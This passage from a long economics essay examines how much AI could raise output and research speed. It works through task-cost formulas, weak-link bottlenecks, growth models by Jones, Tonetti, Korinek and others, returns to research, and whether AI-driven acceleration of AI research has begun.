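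A general formula follows from how the firm divides its budget. Let s be the cost share of the affected tasks and k the fraction of their old cost that remains. Set the old cost of a unit of output at 1 and call the new cost P. The amount of a task that goes into each unit of output changes with its relative price to the power −σ. Spending is price times quantity, so the affected tasks now take up s × (k/P)^(1−σ) of the budget and the others (1−s) × (1/P)^(1−σ). The two shares must add up to 1, which gives P^(1−σ) = (1−s) + s·k^(1−σ). Output per unit of input is 1/P, so it rises by the factor

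[(1−s) + s·k^(1−σ)]^(−1/(1−σ)).

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation between task prices and the price of output. The table shows the gain when the affected tasks make up 30% of costs.

| New cost of the tasks | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old cost | 18% | 20% | 23% |
| A tenth | 37% | 58% | 100% |
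| A hundredth | 42% | 88% | 298% |
| Free and unlimited | 43% | 104% | No limit |

When σ is below one, the unaffected tasks are weak links that limit the gain. This idea is also called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. At σ = 0.5, cutting the cost of desk work by 90% brings more than half of the gain that free desk work would bring. Desk work then takes up only 12% of the budget, so cutting its price further saves much less.

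Extending AI to more tasks avoids that problem. If the affected tasks made up 40% of costs instead of 30%, a tenfold cost cut would bring a gain of 89% at σ = 0.5, about the same as making AI ten times cheaper again at the original 30%. Better results can also count as a lower cost, since a drawing that is twice as useful for the same money is like two drawings for the price of one. So if superhuman AI only did existing desk work better, its extra value would be limited by the same ceiling, while human-level AI that learned some of the site work would raise it.

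The formula also raises the estimate for saturation. With the same exposed share and 80% saving, the gain rises from 18% to 22% if σ is near zero and to 31% if σ is 0.5. If AI were free, the gain would rise from 23% to 30% and 68%, respectively.

All these results assume that the prices of other inputs stay the same, that no new tasks appear, and that freed workers and equipment become equally useful elsewhere. The first assumption is doubtful when the change is large. In the middle scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI raises demand for computers and other capital, which makes capital 4.6% more expensive to rent by 2030. Wages end up 1.9% higher than they would be without AI, compared with 5.5% higher if the price of capital stayed the same.

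### How easily tasks replace one another

Nobody can directly observe σ for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, starting from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which mostly give values between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that substitution between tasks should be harder than substitution between capital and labour, because firms can also replace labour by automating another task.

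Their other evidence is computers' share of the income of US private business, which fell from about 4.3% at the end of the 1990s to about 3.0% recently, even though the amount of computing power grew enormously. With σ above one, falling computer prices would have raised that share. Computers also took over new tasks during those years, which should have raised it too, so the decline is fairly good evidence of weak links.

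The evidence is less clear for the kinds of work AI now does. Korinek and colleagues set σ to 0.5, but they note that published estimates range from below one to above one. The ceiling disappears when σ reaches one, so confidence about the long-run value of AI requires confidence about σ.

### Unlimited software

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Stanford economist Chad Jones (2026) imagines an economy with infinite software. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, and Jones concludes that infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer.

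The formula above gives 4% for the same case, because 1/0.98² is about 1.04. The answers differ because the paper behind the example, by Jones and Tonetti, holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so programmers whose work has become free add nothing elsewhere. If they and their equipment move to other work, the remaining tasks get about 2% more resources, which adds the other 2%.

That difference matters little for software but a great deal for office work in general. Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive tasks, which they take to account for half of labour income and a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, output would rise by about 19% with everything else fixed. It would rise by 78% if all the displaced workers and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as those already doing them.

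Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports another 19% gain from Jones's published essay, this time with cognitive labour's share of inputs raised to 50%, σ at 0.2 and other output again fixed. If workers could move freely between occupations, the gain would be 138%. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, but over 20 years many school leavers could train as electricians instead of accountants, so the 19% describes the first years after a sudden change better than it describes the long run.

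The 2% figure is also limited because it covers only the work that software does now. Human-level AI is valuable mainly because it can do other work, such as bookkeeping or contract review, and the cost share of that work is many times larger.

### Slightly better machines and much better ones

Automation can replace many workers without making the economy much richer. If AI does 30% of an economy's work at 95% of the old cost, output per unit of input rises by only about 1.5%. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call this "so-so automation". Korinek and colleagues point out that all the wages once paid for an automated task go to capital, however small the saving.

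Economist Benjamin Jones (2026) argues in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that automation can benefit workers only if machines far outperform the people they replace. In a related result, Jones and Tonetti find that a firm switches from people to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better or cheaper while people improve slowly.

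In these models, a better machine is one that does more work per dollar, so it need not be superhuman. By that measure, the AI that reviewed supply contracts was a much better machine, though it had no legal skill that the lawyer lacked.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, ask what additional intelligence is worth when physical work stays scarce. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, whose tasks people can do remotely, and a physical sector, which includes surgery and classroom teaching even though both require much thought. In the main version of their model, each sector limits how much the other can add to output.

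Returns to intelligence fall quickly when the two sectors are equally important, σ between them is 0.5 and physical output is fixed. Doubling intelligence then raises total output by 33%. Ten times as much raises it by 82%, a hundred times as much by 98%, and no amount raises it by more than 100%. This limit applies whether the extra intelligence comes from a billion human-level systems or a single superhuman one.

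Kording and Marinescu illustrate this with teaching, where better materials still need a teacher and a classroom, and with food, where they know of no recipe that dramatically improves how much people enjoy a meal. They also cite evidence that people with higher IQs are not proportionately more successful, and that cognitive ability declines slightly among the very highest earners.

The evidence from earnings is weak because human abilities span a narrow range compared with what a superhuman system might do, and because income measures only the value a person captures, which can be much less than the value they create. For example, someone who discovers a cheap vaccine may save millions of lives while earning an ordinary university salary.

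Intelligence can also change the physical sector. A video call replaces a business trip, and a better-designed engine does more work with the same fuel. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, in which case their model allows much larger gains. Saturation is therefore a good guide to what more intelligence adds while factories, hospitals and machines stay as they are, but a poor one to what inventors might add over several decades.

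### When workers become something one can build

The gains so far are one-time increases in output. In explosive growth, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and this can happen without machines that are smarter than people.

In ordinary growth models, an economy can save and build more machines, but it can't expand its workforce in the same way. Each additional machine therefore contributes less than the one before, just as a second digger adds little if nobody is free to drive it. Korinek and colleagues assume that the US labour force will grow by only 0.33% a year. If a machine can do everything a worker does, the supply of workers no longer limits growth in this way.

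Suppose such a machine costs $100,000 to build and earns $40,000 a year after running costs. If its owners spend half of that on more machines, the number of machine workers grows by 20% a year, or more than sixfold in ten years. Earnings per machine need not fall as the number grows, because the machines can also build the factories, diggers and power stations that new workers use.

At this point growth is fast but steady. It becomes explosive if some of the machines do research that makes machine workers cheaper. When the price falls to $50,000, the same reinvestment gives growth of 40% a year, and at $25,000 it gives 80%. Growth speeds up entirely because the machines become cheaper and more numerous, while each one remains only as capable as an ordinary worker or researcher.

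In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones modelled AI as capital that replaces labour in a growing range of tasks. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary of the published version, bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over increasingly complex ones. If there is a limit to the complexity of tasks people can do, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. If enough harder tasks always remain, people keep useful work and their wages may rise indefinitely. The collapse in the first case requires machines that can do the hardest tasks people can do, but not superhuman ones.

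Scarce resources could still stop the process. AI can't create more land, as Conversable Economist notes, and machine workers need energy and metals. These would become the new weak links, although growth could be very fast for a while before they limited it.

Partial automation can also raise output quickly, as Korinek and colleagues illustrate with three scenarios for 2030. They give the scenarios no probabilities. The Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells AI, published the paper.

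| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of labour's tasks done with AI, weighted by pay | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving on each of these tasks | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Approximate gain in total factor productivity from these savings | 0.7% | 3% | 14% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

GDP rises by more than twice as much as productivity in each scenario. Much of the difference comes from added capital, including computers that do work people used to do. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year, though nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. AI does its tasks at a little under half the old cost, a saving that human-level systems could achieve.

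These scenarios leave out rapid progress in robotics, so physical work remains a bottleneck. They also leave out much of the feedback from research to further automation. The value of faster research depends on weak links within research itself, and the same cost formula applies there.

### Jones and Tonetti's accounting of the past

US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and electricity, antibiotics and computers did not permanently change that rate. Conversable Economist takes this as a reason to expect modest effects from AI for a decade or two. But none of those inventions could replace labour across nearly all tasks, so the record is better evidence about partial automation than about full human-level AI.

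Jones and Tonetti measure how much of past growth came from automation. They divide growth in total factor productivity into a part that would occur anyway and an extra part from machines improving faster than people. The extra part counts only in proportion to capital's share of income. For US private business from 1950 to 2023, their calculation is roughly

−0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% = 1.2% a year.

The 3.6% is their estimate of how much faster machines improved than people did, and it accounts for almost the whole result. They then calculate that if firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for more tasks than in 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared. The machines would have kept getting better at the same third of the tasks, while people did the rest at nearly their old speed.

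This strongly supports the value of extending AI to more tasks, but the figure depends heavily on uncertain assumptions. Jones and Tonetti had no historical record of which tasks firms had automated, so they asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By these estimates, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If automation was actually half as fast, machines improved only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, and most of the result disappears. Lowering σ from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the lost growth from 87% to 57%.

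Jones and Tonetti's estimates also changed between drafts. In an early 2026 abstract, they put the lead of machines over labour and other sources of growth at 5 percentage points or more. In the March version, they put the lead over labour at 3 points or more. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes about half of past growth to automation.

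### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future with a model in which new ideas improve machines, machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. In the slower simulation, automation continues as it has in private business since 1950. In the faster one, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry.

The latest figures come from Jones's talk in May 2026. In the slower simulation, income per person in 2060 is 15% higher than if growth stayed at 2% a year. The figure was 13% in the March version and 19% in the early draft. In the faster simulation, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, up from nearly 10% in the March version, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so that date marks where the model stops being useful.

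The US economy does not seem to be on the faster path. In the March version of that simulation, income per person grows at an annual rate of more than 4% in 2020 and more than 6% in 2030. Actual US output per hour has lately grown by only about 2% a year.

The long-run result of the slower simulation deserves little weight. It depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself through new ideas and automation. Growth eventually settles at

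Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

when Φ is below one, and explodes when Φ is above one. Jones and Tonetti estimate Φ at 0.95 and assume population growth of 1%, which gives eventual growth of 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, the answer would be 9%, and at 0.98 it would be 49%. No data on automation are good enough to tell these values apart. The projections for the next few decades depend less on Φ, because the economy takes so long to approach its final growth rate.

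The last few tasks matter more. If machines became infinitely productive at 95% of tasks but could never do the other 5%, output would rise 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3 with everything else fixed. It would rise about 72-fold if all the freed labour and equipment could move to the remaining 5%. In either case, growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at those remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

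Their examples of tasks that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Ordinary people do all of these well. On this account, growth stays slow because machines have not yet reached human level at some tasks, and superhuman performance at other tasks would do little to speed it up.

### The critics of weak links

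In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. AI researchers tend to focus on how fast the best abilities improve, while Jones and Tonetti focus on the tasks that improve most slowly.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts that weak links exist but disputes how long they will require human labour. It predicts general-purpose robots about as capable as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that once machines can do the remaining human tasks, σ between those tasks and the rest will no longer matter much, and energy and similar constraints will limit growth instead. The post also notes that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

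The objection about the data is fair, because a trend measured before AI could do general office work can't show how fast automation will go afterwards. The date for robots is much less certain. Bayesian Investor extends the rapid progress on software tasks to physical ones, but METR found far shorter time horizons even for tasks that involved looking at a screen and clicking. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a DARPA desert race in 2005 and are still spreading more than 20 years later.

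Other economists argue that growth could explode despite weak links if automation is fast enough. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In this simulation, income approaches infinity within six years.

Much of the rapid growth in a model of this kind comes from the assumed elasticity. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which answers Jones and Tonetti directly, sets σ at one, so slow human tasks can't hold back output. The article accepts that such bottlenecks are important in reality but argues that automating new tasks quickly enough can make up for them. It adds that growth close to the threshold might take many decades to become dramatic.

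Both camps expect growth to accelerate greatly if machines take over nearly all human tasks, but they disagree about how soon that will happen. Neither camp's argument requires machines to exceed the best people at any particular task, although a superhuman inventor might bring capable robots sooner.

### Things that people cannot do

Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists who studied the help desk assistant, makes the case for looking beyond human abilities in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. The essay argues that developers, managers and governments put too much effort into machines that imitate and replace people, and too little into machines that help people do new things. According to the essay, workers who are easy to replace lose their bargaining power, and society misses the larger gains from new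 abilities.

Brynjolfsson imagines that the Greek inventor Daedalus had built robots that could do every job in ancient Greece, such as making pots, weaving cloth, herding sheep and repairing carts. Nobody would have needed to work, but people would still have lived without antibiotics, aeroplanes or telephones. Most of the improvement in living standards since then has come from goods and services that no ancient worker could have supplied at any price.

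This is a good argument that new things matter more than cheaper old ones, but a weaker argument that inventing them requires superhuman AI. People invented antibiotics and aeroplanes, so the Greek robots might in time have invented them too if they had matched human researchers and not only potters. Brynjolfsson also wants machines that extend what people can do, as microscopes do, which is different from wanting a system that surpasses people and works alone.

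Models with a fixed list of tasks can't be used to test the argument. If robots did every task on the Greek list at no cost, s would be 1, k would be 0, and the formula would give infinite output, but only of pots, cloth and carts. The formula leaves out penicillin, because penicillin had no cost share before anyone discovered it.

Adding new tasks to such a model doesn't solve the problem by itself. Jones and Tonetti point out that when all tasks are weak links, adding a necessary task can easily reduce output, since producers have one more thing to get right. They therefore treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks such as tilling. They also tried a version with new kinds of goods, but it was much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions. Korinek and colleagues allow new tasks, but these enter at the same cost as existing human work and don't raise output just by being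 new.

A real test would have to estimate how much buyers would value goods that don't exist yet, and whether human-level researchers could invent them. Measured cost shares can't supply either estimate.

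## The value of research and how much of it AI could add

Most goods that didn't exist a century ago came out of research, so research's past contribution to growth is a rough guide to the value of faster invention. Estimates of that contribution differ more than fourfold. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have described scientific progress as one of AI's main benefits to people, but two researchers at Epoch AI think most of AI's economic value lies outside research.

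### How much growth comes from research

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett estimate that research explains about a fifth of US labour productivity growth. Productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to research paid for by private firms. Public research makes up only a quarter of research spending, but it may benefit other firms more than private research does. A 2023 study attributed a quarter of total factor productivity growth to it, or another 0.2 points, which brings the total for research to 0.4 points.

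About half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment. Erdil and Barnett attribute much of the rest to better management, learning on the job and the spread of know-how between firms. The United States invests about $5 trillion a year in capital and $1 trillion in private research, and capital also contributes five times as much to growth as private research does.

A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, which Erdil and Barnett put at roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. If those proportions held for very large changes, ten times as much labour would quadruple output, while ten times as much research would raise it by about 32%. Employers spend about twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that AI will create most of its value by automating ordinary work, because most spending on labour goes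 to such work.

Their figures show less clearly where the first AI workers would be most useful. In a hypothetical economy with 2,000 ordinary workers and 100 researchers, all on the same pay, adding 20 human-level AI workers to the ordinary workforce would enlarge it by 1% and raise output by 0.6%. Adding them to research instead would enlarge the research workforce by 20%. Pay accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so these extra researchers, without extra equipment, would eventually raise output by about 1.5%.

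That advantage would disappear at about 270 researchers. Beyond that, roughly seven in every eight additional AI workers would be worth more in ordinary jobs. So Erdil and Barnett can be right about where most AI labour should go even if the economy has too few researchers today.

Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI will automate research early. They looked at 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would be enough for six, including only one of the five most important. The other tasks include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. They argue that by the time AI can do all of a scientist's work, it will already be able to do most other jobs.

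This argument is more convincing for medicine than for mathematics or software, where researchers don't need a laboratory. Laboratories can also divide the work, with AI planning studies and analysing data while technicians prepare samples. And some research tolerates mistakes better than ordinary jobs such as surgery do, because a software researcher, for example, can try ten ideas and keep the one that works.

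### What a dollar of research returns

One objection to this accounting is that it misses spillovers, the benefits of an invention that go to customers, imitators and later inventors. Spillovers are hard to trace one by one. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers (2022) therefore compare all research spending with all the growth that follows, which counts failed projects as costs and spillovers as benefits.

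Suppose the United States stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly the same projects. It would save the 2.7% of national income that it normally spends on research. But every later invention would arrive a year late, so income would be 1.8% lower in each following year, if research causes all growth in income per person. At a discount rate of 5%, a permanent loss of 1.8% a year is worth 1.8/0.05 = 36% of one year's income. The benefit per dollar is therefore 36/2.7, or about $13. In general, the ratio is

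(growth due to research / discount rate) / (research spending as a share of income).

Erdil and Barnett dispute the assumption that research causes all growth. The table shows how the result changes when this and two other assumptions vary, with the discount rate still at 5%.

| Assumption | Benefit per dollar of research |
|---|---|
| Research causes all 1.8 points of growth | $13.30 |
| The same, but the benefits arrive ten years later | $8.20 |
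| The same as the first row, but the cost includes investment in new equipment | $5.30 |
| Research causes only 0.4 points of growth | $3.00 |

Marginal Revolution's *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2020), a blog post on an earlier draft, gets the third figure by multiplying the return by 0.4. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, reports a range of $4 to $20.

Even in the last row, research returns three times its cost. Research can have high returns and still contribute little to growth because the country spends so little on it. Spillovers are a good reason to do more research, but they don't show that research causes most growth. Erdil and Barnett add that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, published estimates would imply that 1% more research raises output by about 0.3%, half the effect of 1% more labour.

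Another reply, which is harder to answer, is that national income mostly leaves out some of the benefits of research. A drug that gives retired people five more healthy years may hardly change output, so the formula counts the cost of developing it but little of its benefit. If health took up a fifth of research spending (an invented figure), leaving out that cost would raise the $13.30 to $16.60, even with no value placed on the lives saved. Jones and Summers also point out that price statistics understate improvements in products, and that other countries benefit from American inventions. Erdil and Barnett's comparison could therefore be correct about output and still undervalue research.

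All these returns are averages over existing research. The next project may be worth less than the average, especially if AI adds many researchers at once.

It's also possible that inventing is no longer what holds growth back. Inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. One well-known explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find. For example, keeping up the historical pace of improvement in computer chips takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes newer evidence against this explanation from four decades of data on US firms. Firms got at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and ideas helped a firm grow about as much as before, but something else was slowing the growth of all firms.

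The cause isn't clear from the firm data. EIG's suggested explanations are a slower spread of ideas between firms, an ageing population, and large companies using political influence against competitors. If the slower spread of ideas is the cause, AI that helps ordinary firms adopt existing methods might do more for growth than AI that invents new ones, and it wouldn't need superhuman ability.

### What speeds research up

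Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models how much machines can accelerate research on a fixed budget. Machines here include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. The result depends on three quantities:

- the share of research tasks that machines do, written γ
- how good machines are at those tasks, meaning how much they get done per dollar compared with people
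- the strength of bottlenecks, written θ, where a lower number means that the worst-performed tasks hold back the rest more.

In a project with two equally important tasks, one done at level 1 and the other at level 100, θ determines the overall level. If θ is 1, the overall level is the ordinary average, 50.5. If θ is 0, it is 10. If θ is −1, it is about 2, and under strict bottlenecks, where θ is minus infinity, it is 1. An elasticity of substitution of 0.5 corresponds to θ = −1. The earlier formula for cheaper tasks also applies here, with shares of research spending instead of shares of production cost.

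In the model, when machines improve slightly, the percentage gain in research speed equals the percentage improvement in the machines times their share of research spending. If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines and they become 1% more productive, its research goes about 0.33% faster.

Larger improvements bring less than this rule suggests, because people's tasks become the bottleneck. Suppose machines do half the tasks at the same cost as human labour, so each half takes half the budget. If machines then become infinitely good at their half, it costs nothing, and the laboratory can spend its whole budget on the human half, which doubles the amount of human work. Under strict bottlenecks, research therefore goes twice as fast. At θ = −1, unlimited machine work doubles the result again, so research goes four times as fast. These are the largest speedups that more intelligent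 machines can bring while people do the other half.

Some of that fourfold gain has already happened if machines are cheaper than people at their tasks. In Jones's example, machines do half the tasks but take only a third of the budget. At θ = −1, they therefore get four times as much done per dollar as people would. This already makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be if machines only matched human cost. Unlimited ability at those tasks would then multiply its speed by a further 2.25.

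The next table applies Jones's formula to the same example. A value of 1 is the present speed of research.

| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | Machines as good as now | Ten times as good | Unlimited ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.25 |
| A quarter | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Half | 1.4 | 4.1 | 9 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | No limit |

Giving machines unlimited ability at the tasks they already do has the same effect as letting them do every task at their present quality. Jones concludes that extending AI to more research tasks probably matters much more than making it extraordinarily good at a few.

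The table also shows that human-level AI could greatly speed up progress. Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. If machines did every research task, they would need to do about 18 times as much per dollar as people to reach that speed. A system that matched human researchers at an eighteenth of the cost would therefore be transformative. In the contract example, AI's computing cost was about a two-hundredth of the lawyer's fee, although research would also need equipment and experiments, whose costs are harder to reduce.

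The strength of real bottlenecks is uncertain. The best direct evidence comes from a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which estimated θ below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But it measured how the abilities of different people combine, not those of people and machines. Experience with computers also suggests that bottlenecks are strong. An economist would need a lifetime to do by hand a calculation that a computer finishes in a minute, yet computers have not made economics progress thousands of times faster. Jones similarly argues that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, greatly improved one step in drug design but sped up the whole process much less.

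The gains would also vary by field. Very capable AI could greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, but it would help less in drug development and particle physics, which depend heavily on experiments. Sectors that improve slowly would then limit economic growth further, because people would still need food, housing and care even if chip design improved a hundredfold.

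Even a much smaller acceleration would matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's level, instead of about 15 times.

### Questions far from known answers

Jones's model measures research by how much gets done per dollar and doesn't distinguish a routine experiment from a question nobody knows how to approach. *Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) models that difference by placing questions along a line, with a single known answer in the middle. Questions close together have similar answers, and uncertainty about an answer grows with the question's distance from the known one.

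A routine worker answers by extrapolating from what is known, as a junior doctor applies a standard diagnosis. The value of the answer falls steadily with distance and reaches zero at a distance q. Beyond that point, a guess would do more harm than good, so the worker gives no answer. A "genius" works out the exact answer to any question, but this takes more effort the further the question lies from existing knowledge. If d is the distance, the net values are

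routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero beyond q

genius: 1 − ηd²,

where η sets how quickly the genius's costs rise. For illustration, let the line run half a unit to each side of the known answer, with q = 0.25 and η = 2.

| Distance from the known answer | Value from a routine worker | Value from a genius | Advantage of the genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
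| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When geniuses are scarce, they are most useful on questions at the distance where routine workers have to give up, which is 0.25 in this example. Geniuses are less needed for nearer questions, and farther ones take more effort.

Agrawal and colleagues then add AI geniuses that are less efficient than human ones. At first, managers give the AI geniuses the same kinds of questions they had given human geniuses. The human geniuses then move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Later, managers also give AI the routine questions. If AI becomes nearly as efficient as human geniuses, it may displace routine workers completely. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, notes that the empirical evidence on displacement is mixed.

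An imitative system that extrapolates from past work resembles the routine worker. If buyers' questions were spread evenly along the line, unlimited routine work would produce a value of 0.25 in the example, or 30% of the 0.83 that geniuses would produce by answering everything. If 90% of the questions lay within the routine worker's range, which seems closer to ordinary office work, routine work would capture 48% of the available value. The share depends so heavily on the chosen numbers that we can't use the model to estimate how much of the real economy's value an imitative system could capture.

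The routine worker also isn't a perfect match for imitative AI. The paper's examples of geniuses include senior lawyers who develop new legal theories and specialists who diagnose unusual cases. These geniuses are all people, so an AI that equalled them would still be human-level. Byrnes and his critics disagreed about whether an AI could learn to do so by imitation. An imitator might copy a specialist's method of reasoning and use it on a new case, or it might copy only the conclusions and fail when a case differs too much from past ones.

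In the model, a genius's answer helps only with the question at hand, but published research also helps people answer related questions. Suppose a genius answers the question at one end of the line and everyone can use the result. Routine workers can then estimate the answers between two known points, which is easier than extrapolating from one, and the total value they produce rises from 0.25 to about 0.46. A discovery that imitative AI could never make might therefore create most of its value by helping imitative AI answer related questions.

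### When AI research could speed itself up

AI research is unusual because its results can improve the researchers. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, each about as good as a person. After 12 months, they make their own software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run 2,000. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress never accelerates. If each takes exactly twice as much work, every doubling takes a year.

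No researcher in this example becomes better than a person, so large numbers of human-level researchers are enough in principle, provided that new ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion, but his conclusion depends on the same condition.

Davidson and colleagues derive a general condition for explosive growth from two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one field of research makes research in others more productive, as when better software helps engineers design chips. In the second, a richer economy pays for more research and more chips. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Their six-year simulation assumes that AI has already automated all software research, so it describes what would follow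 and doesn't predict when that automation will happen.

The research group Forethought estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone: about 50% for better software, about 65% for better chip technology, and about 80% for producing more chips. Producing more chips also depends most on ordinary work, such as building factories and power stations. This fits Erdil and Barnett's view that AI would have to spread through much of the economy before progress could keep accelerating.

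### Whether it has started

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) test the software loop with available data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They measure ability by Epoch's index, on which gaining one point requires increasing either computing power or software efficiency by roughly 15%. They assume that a given percentage increase in research effort eventually raises software efficiency by the same percentage, because both have roughly tripled every year. On that assumption, progress can accelerate without more chips or people only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

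When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies found no clear benefit from AI for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points.

Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because research needs computing as well as labour. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

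The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% would already exceed it. The data therefore can't rule out that acceleration has begun, although the survey results make it less likely.

AI is also contributing more to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

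### What more researchers can't replace

AI systems that do research need chips for their experiments as well as chips to run on. By one estimate, experiments and other work outside the final training runs used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. If a company doubles the number of these systems without adding chips, each has fewer chips for testing ideas.

How much this matters depends on how easily researchers can make up for missing experiments, for instance by choosing them better. Erdil and Barnett point to US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They argue that a similar figure in AI research would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency improved tenfold. Researchers' pay has made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. With that share, an elasticity of 0.7 and a fixed number of chips, an unlimited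 supply of free researchers would make research only about 2.6 times as fast. If the elasticity were one or more, there would be no such limit. An attempt to estimate it for AI research was inconclusive, so 2.6 is only an illustration of how strong the bottleneck could be.

Acceleration could also stop because AI improves only part of the process. Suppose two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting the cost of that step by 90% would cut the total by 45%, and making it free would cut the total by 50%. Progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other step too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing software run faster, and to help less with designing new kinds of model.

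For the same reason, AI could become much better at AI research without becoming much better at most other work. It might improve quickly at programming and mathematics, because computers can check the results, but remain mediocre at advising a client or running a hospital ward. In that case, even a strong feedback loop in AI research would let AI capture little of the value of ordinary labour.

The calculation assumes that more copies of a system can substitute for a more capable one. In one version of the model by Cunningham and colleagues, a one-point gain on Epoch's index is equivalent to having between 16% and 35% more copies. A ten-point gain would then be equivalent to having between 4.5 and 20 times as many, and a company could get the same research from many weaker systems as from a few stronger ones. This assumption seems reasonable when the work consists of running and comparing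 many experiments. It's much less certain for a problem that needs one unusual idea, because a thousand researchers with the same training may all miss it.

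## Discoveries and research work in practice

In a few cases, AI has produced results that specialists had sought for years without success. Much more often, it speeds up ordinary research work such as analysing data, writing code or drafting a paper. Discoveries get most of the attention, but estimates of their monetary value are rare, and the clearest saving comes from a small change in how Google runs its data centres.

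### Proteins and hurricanes

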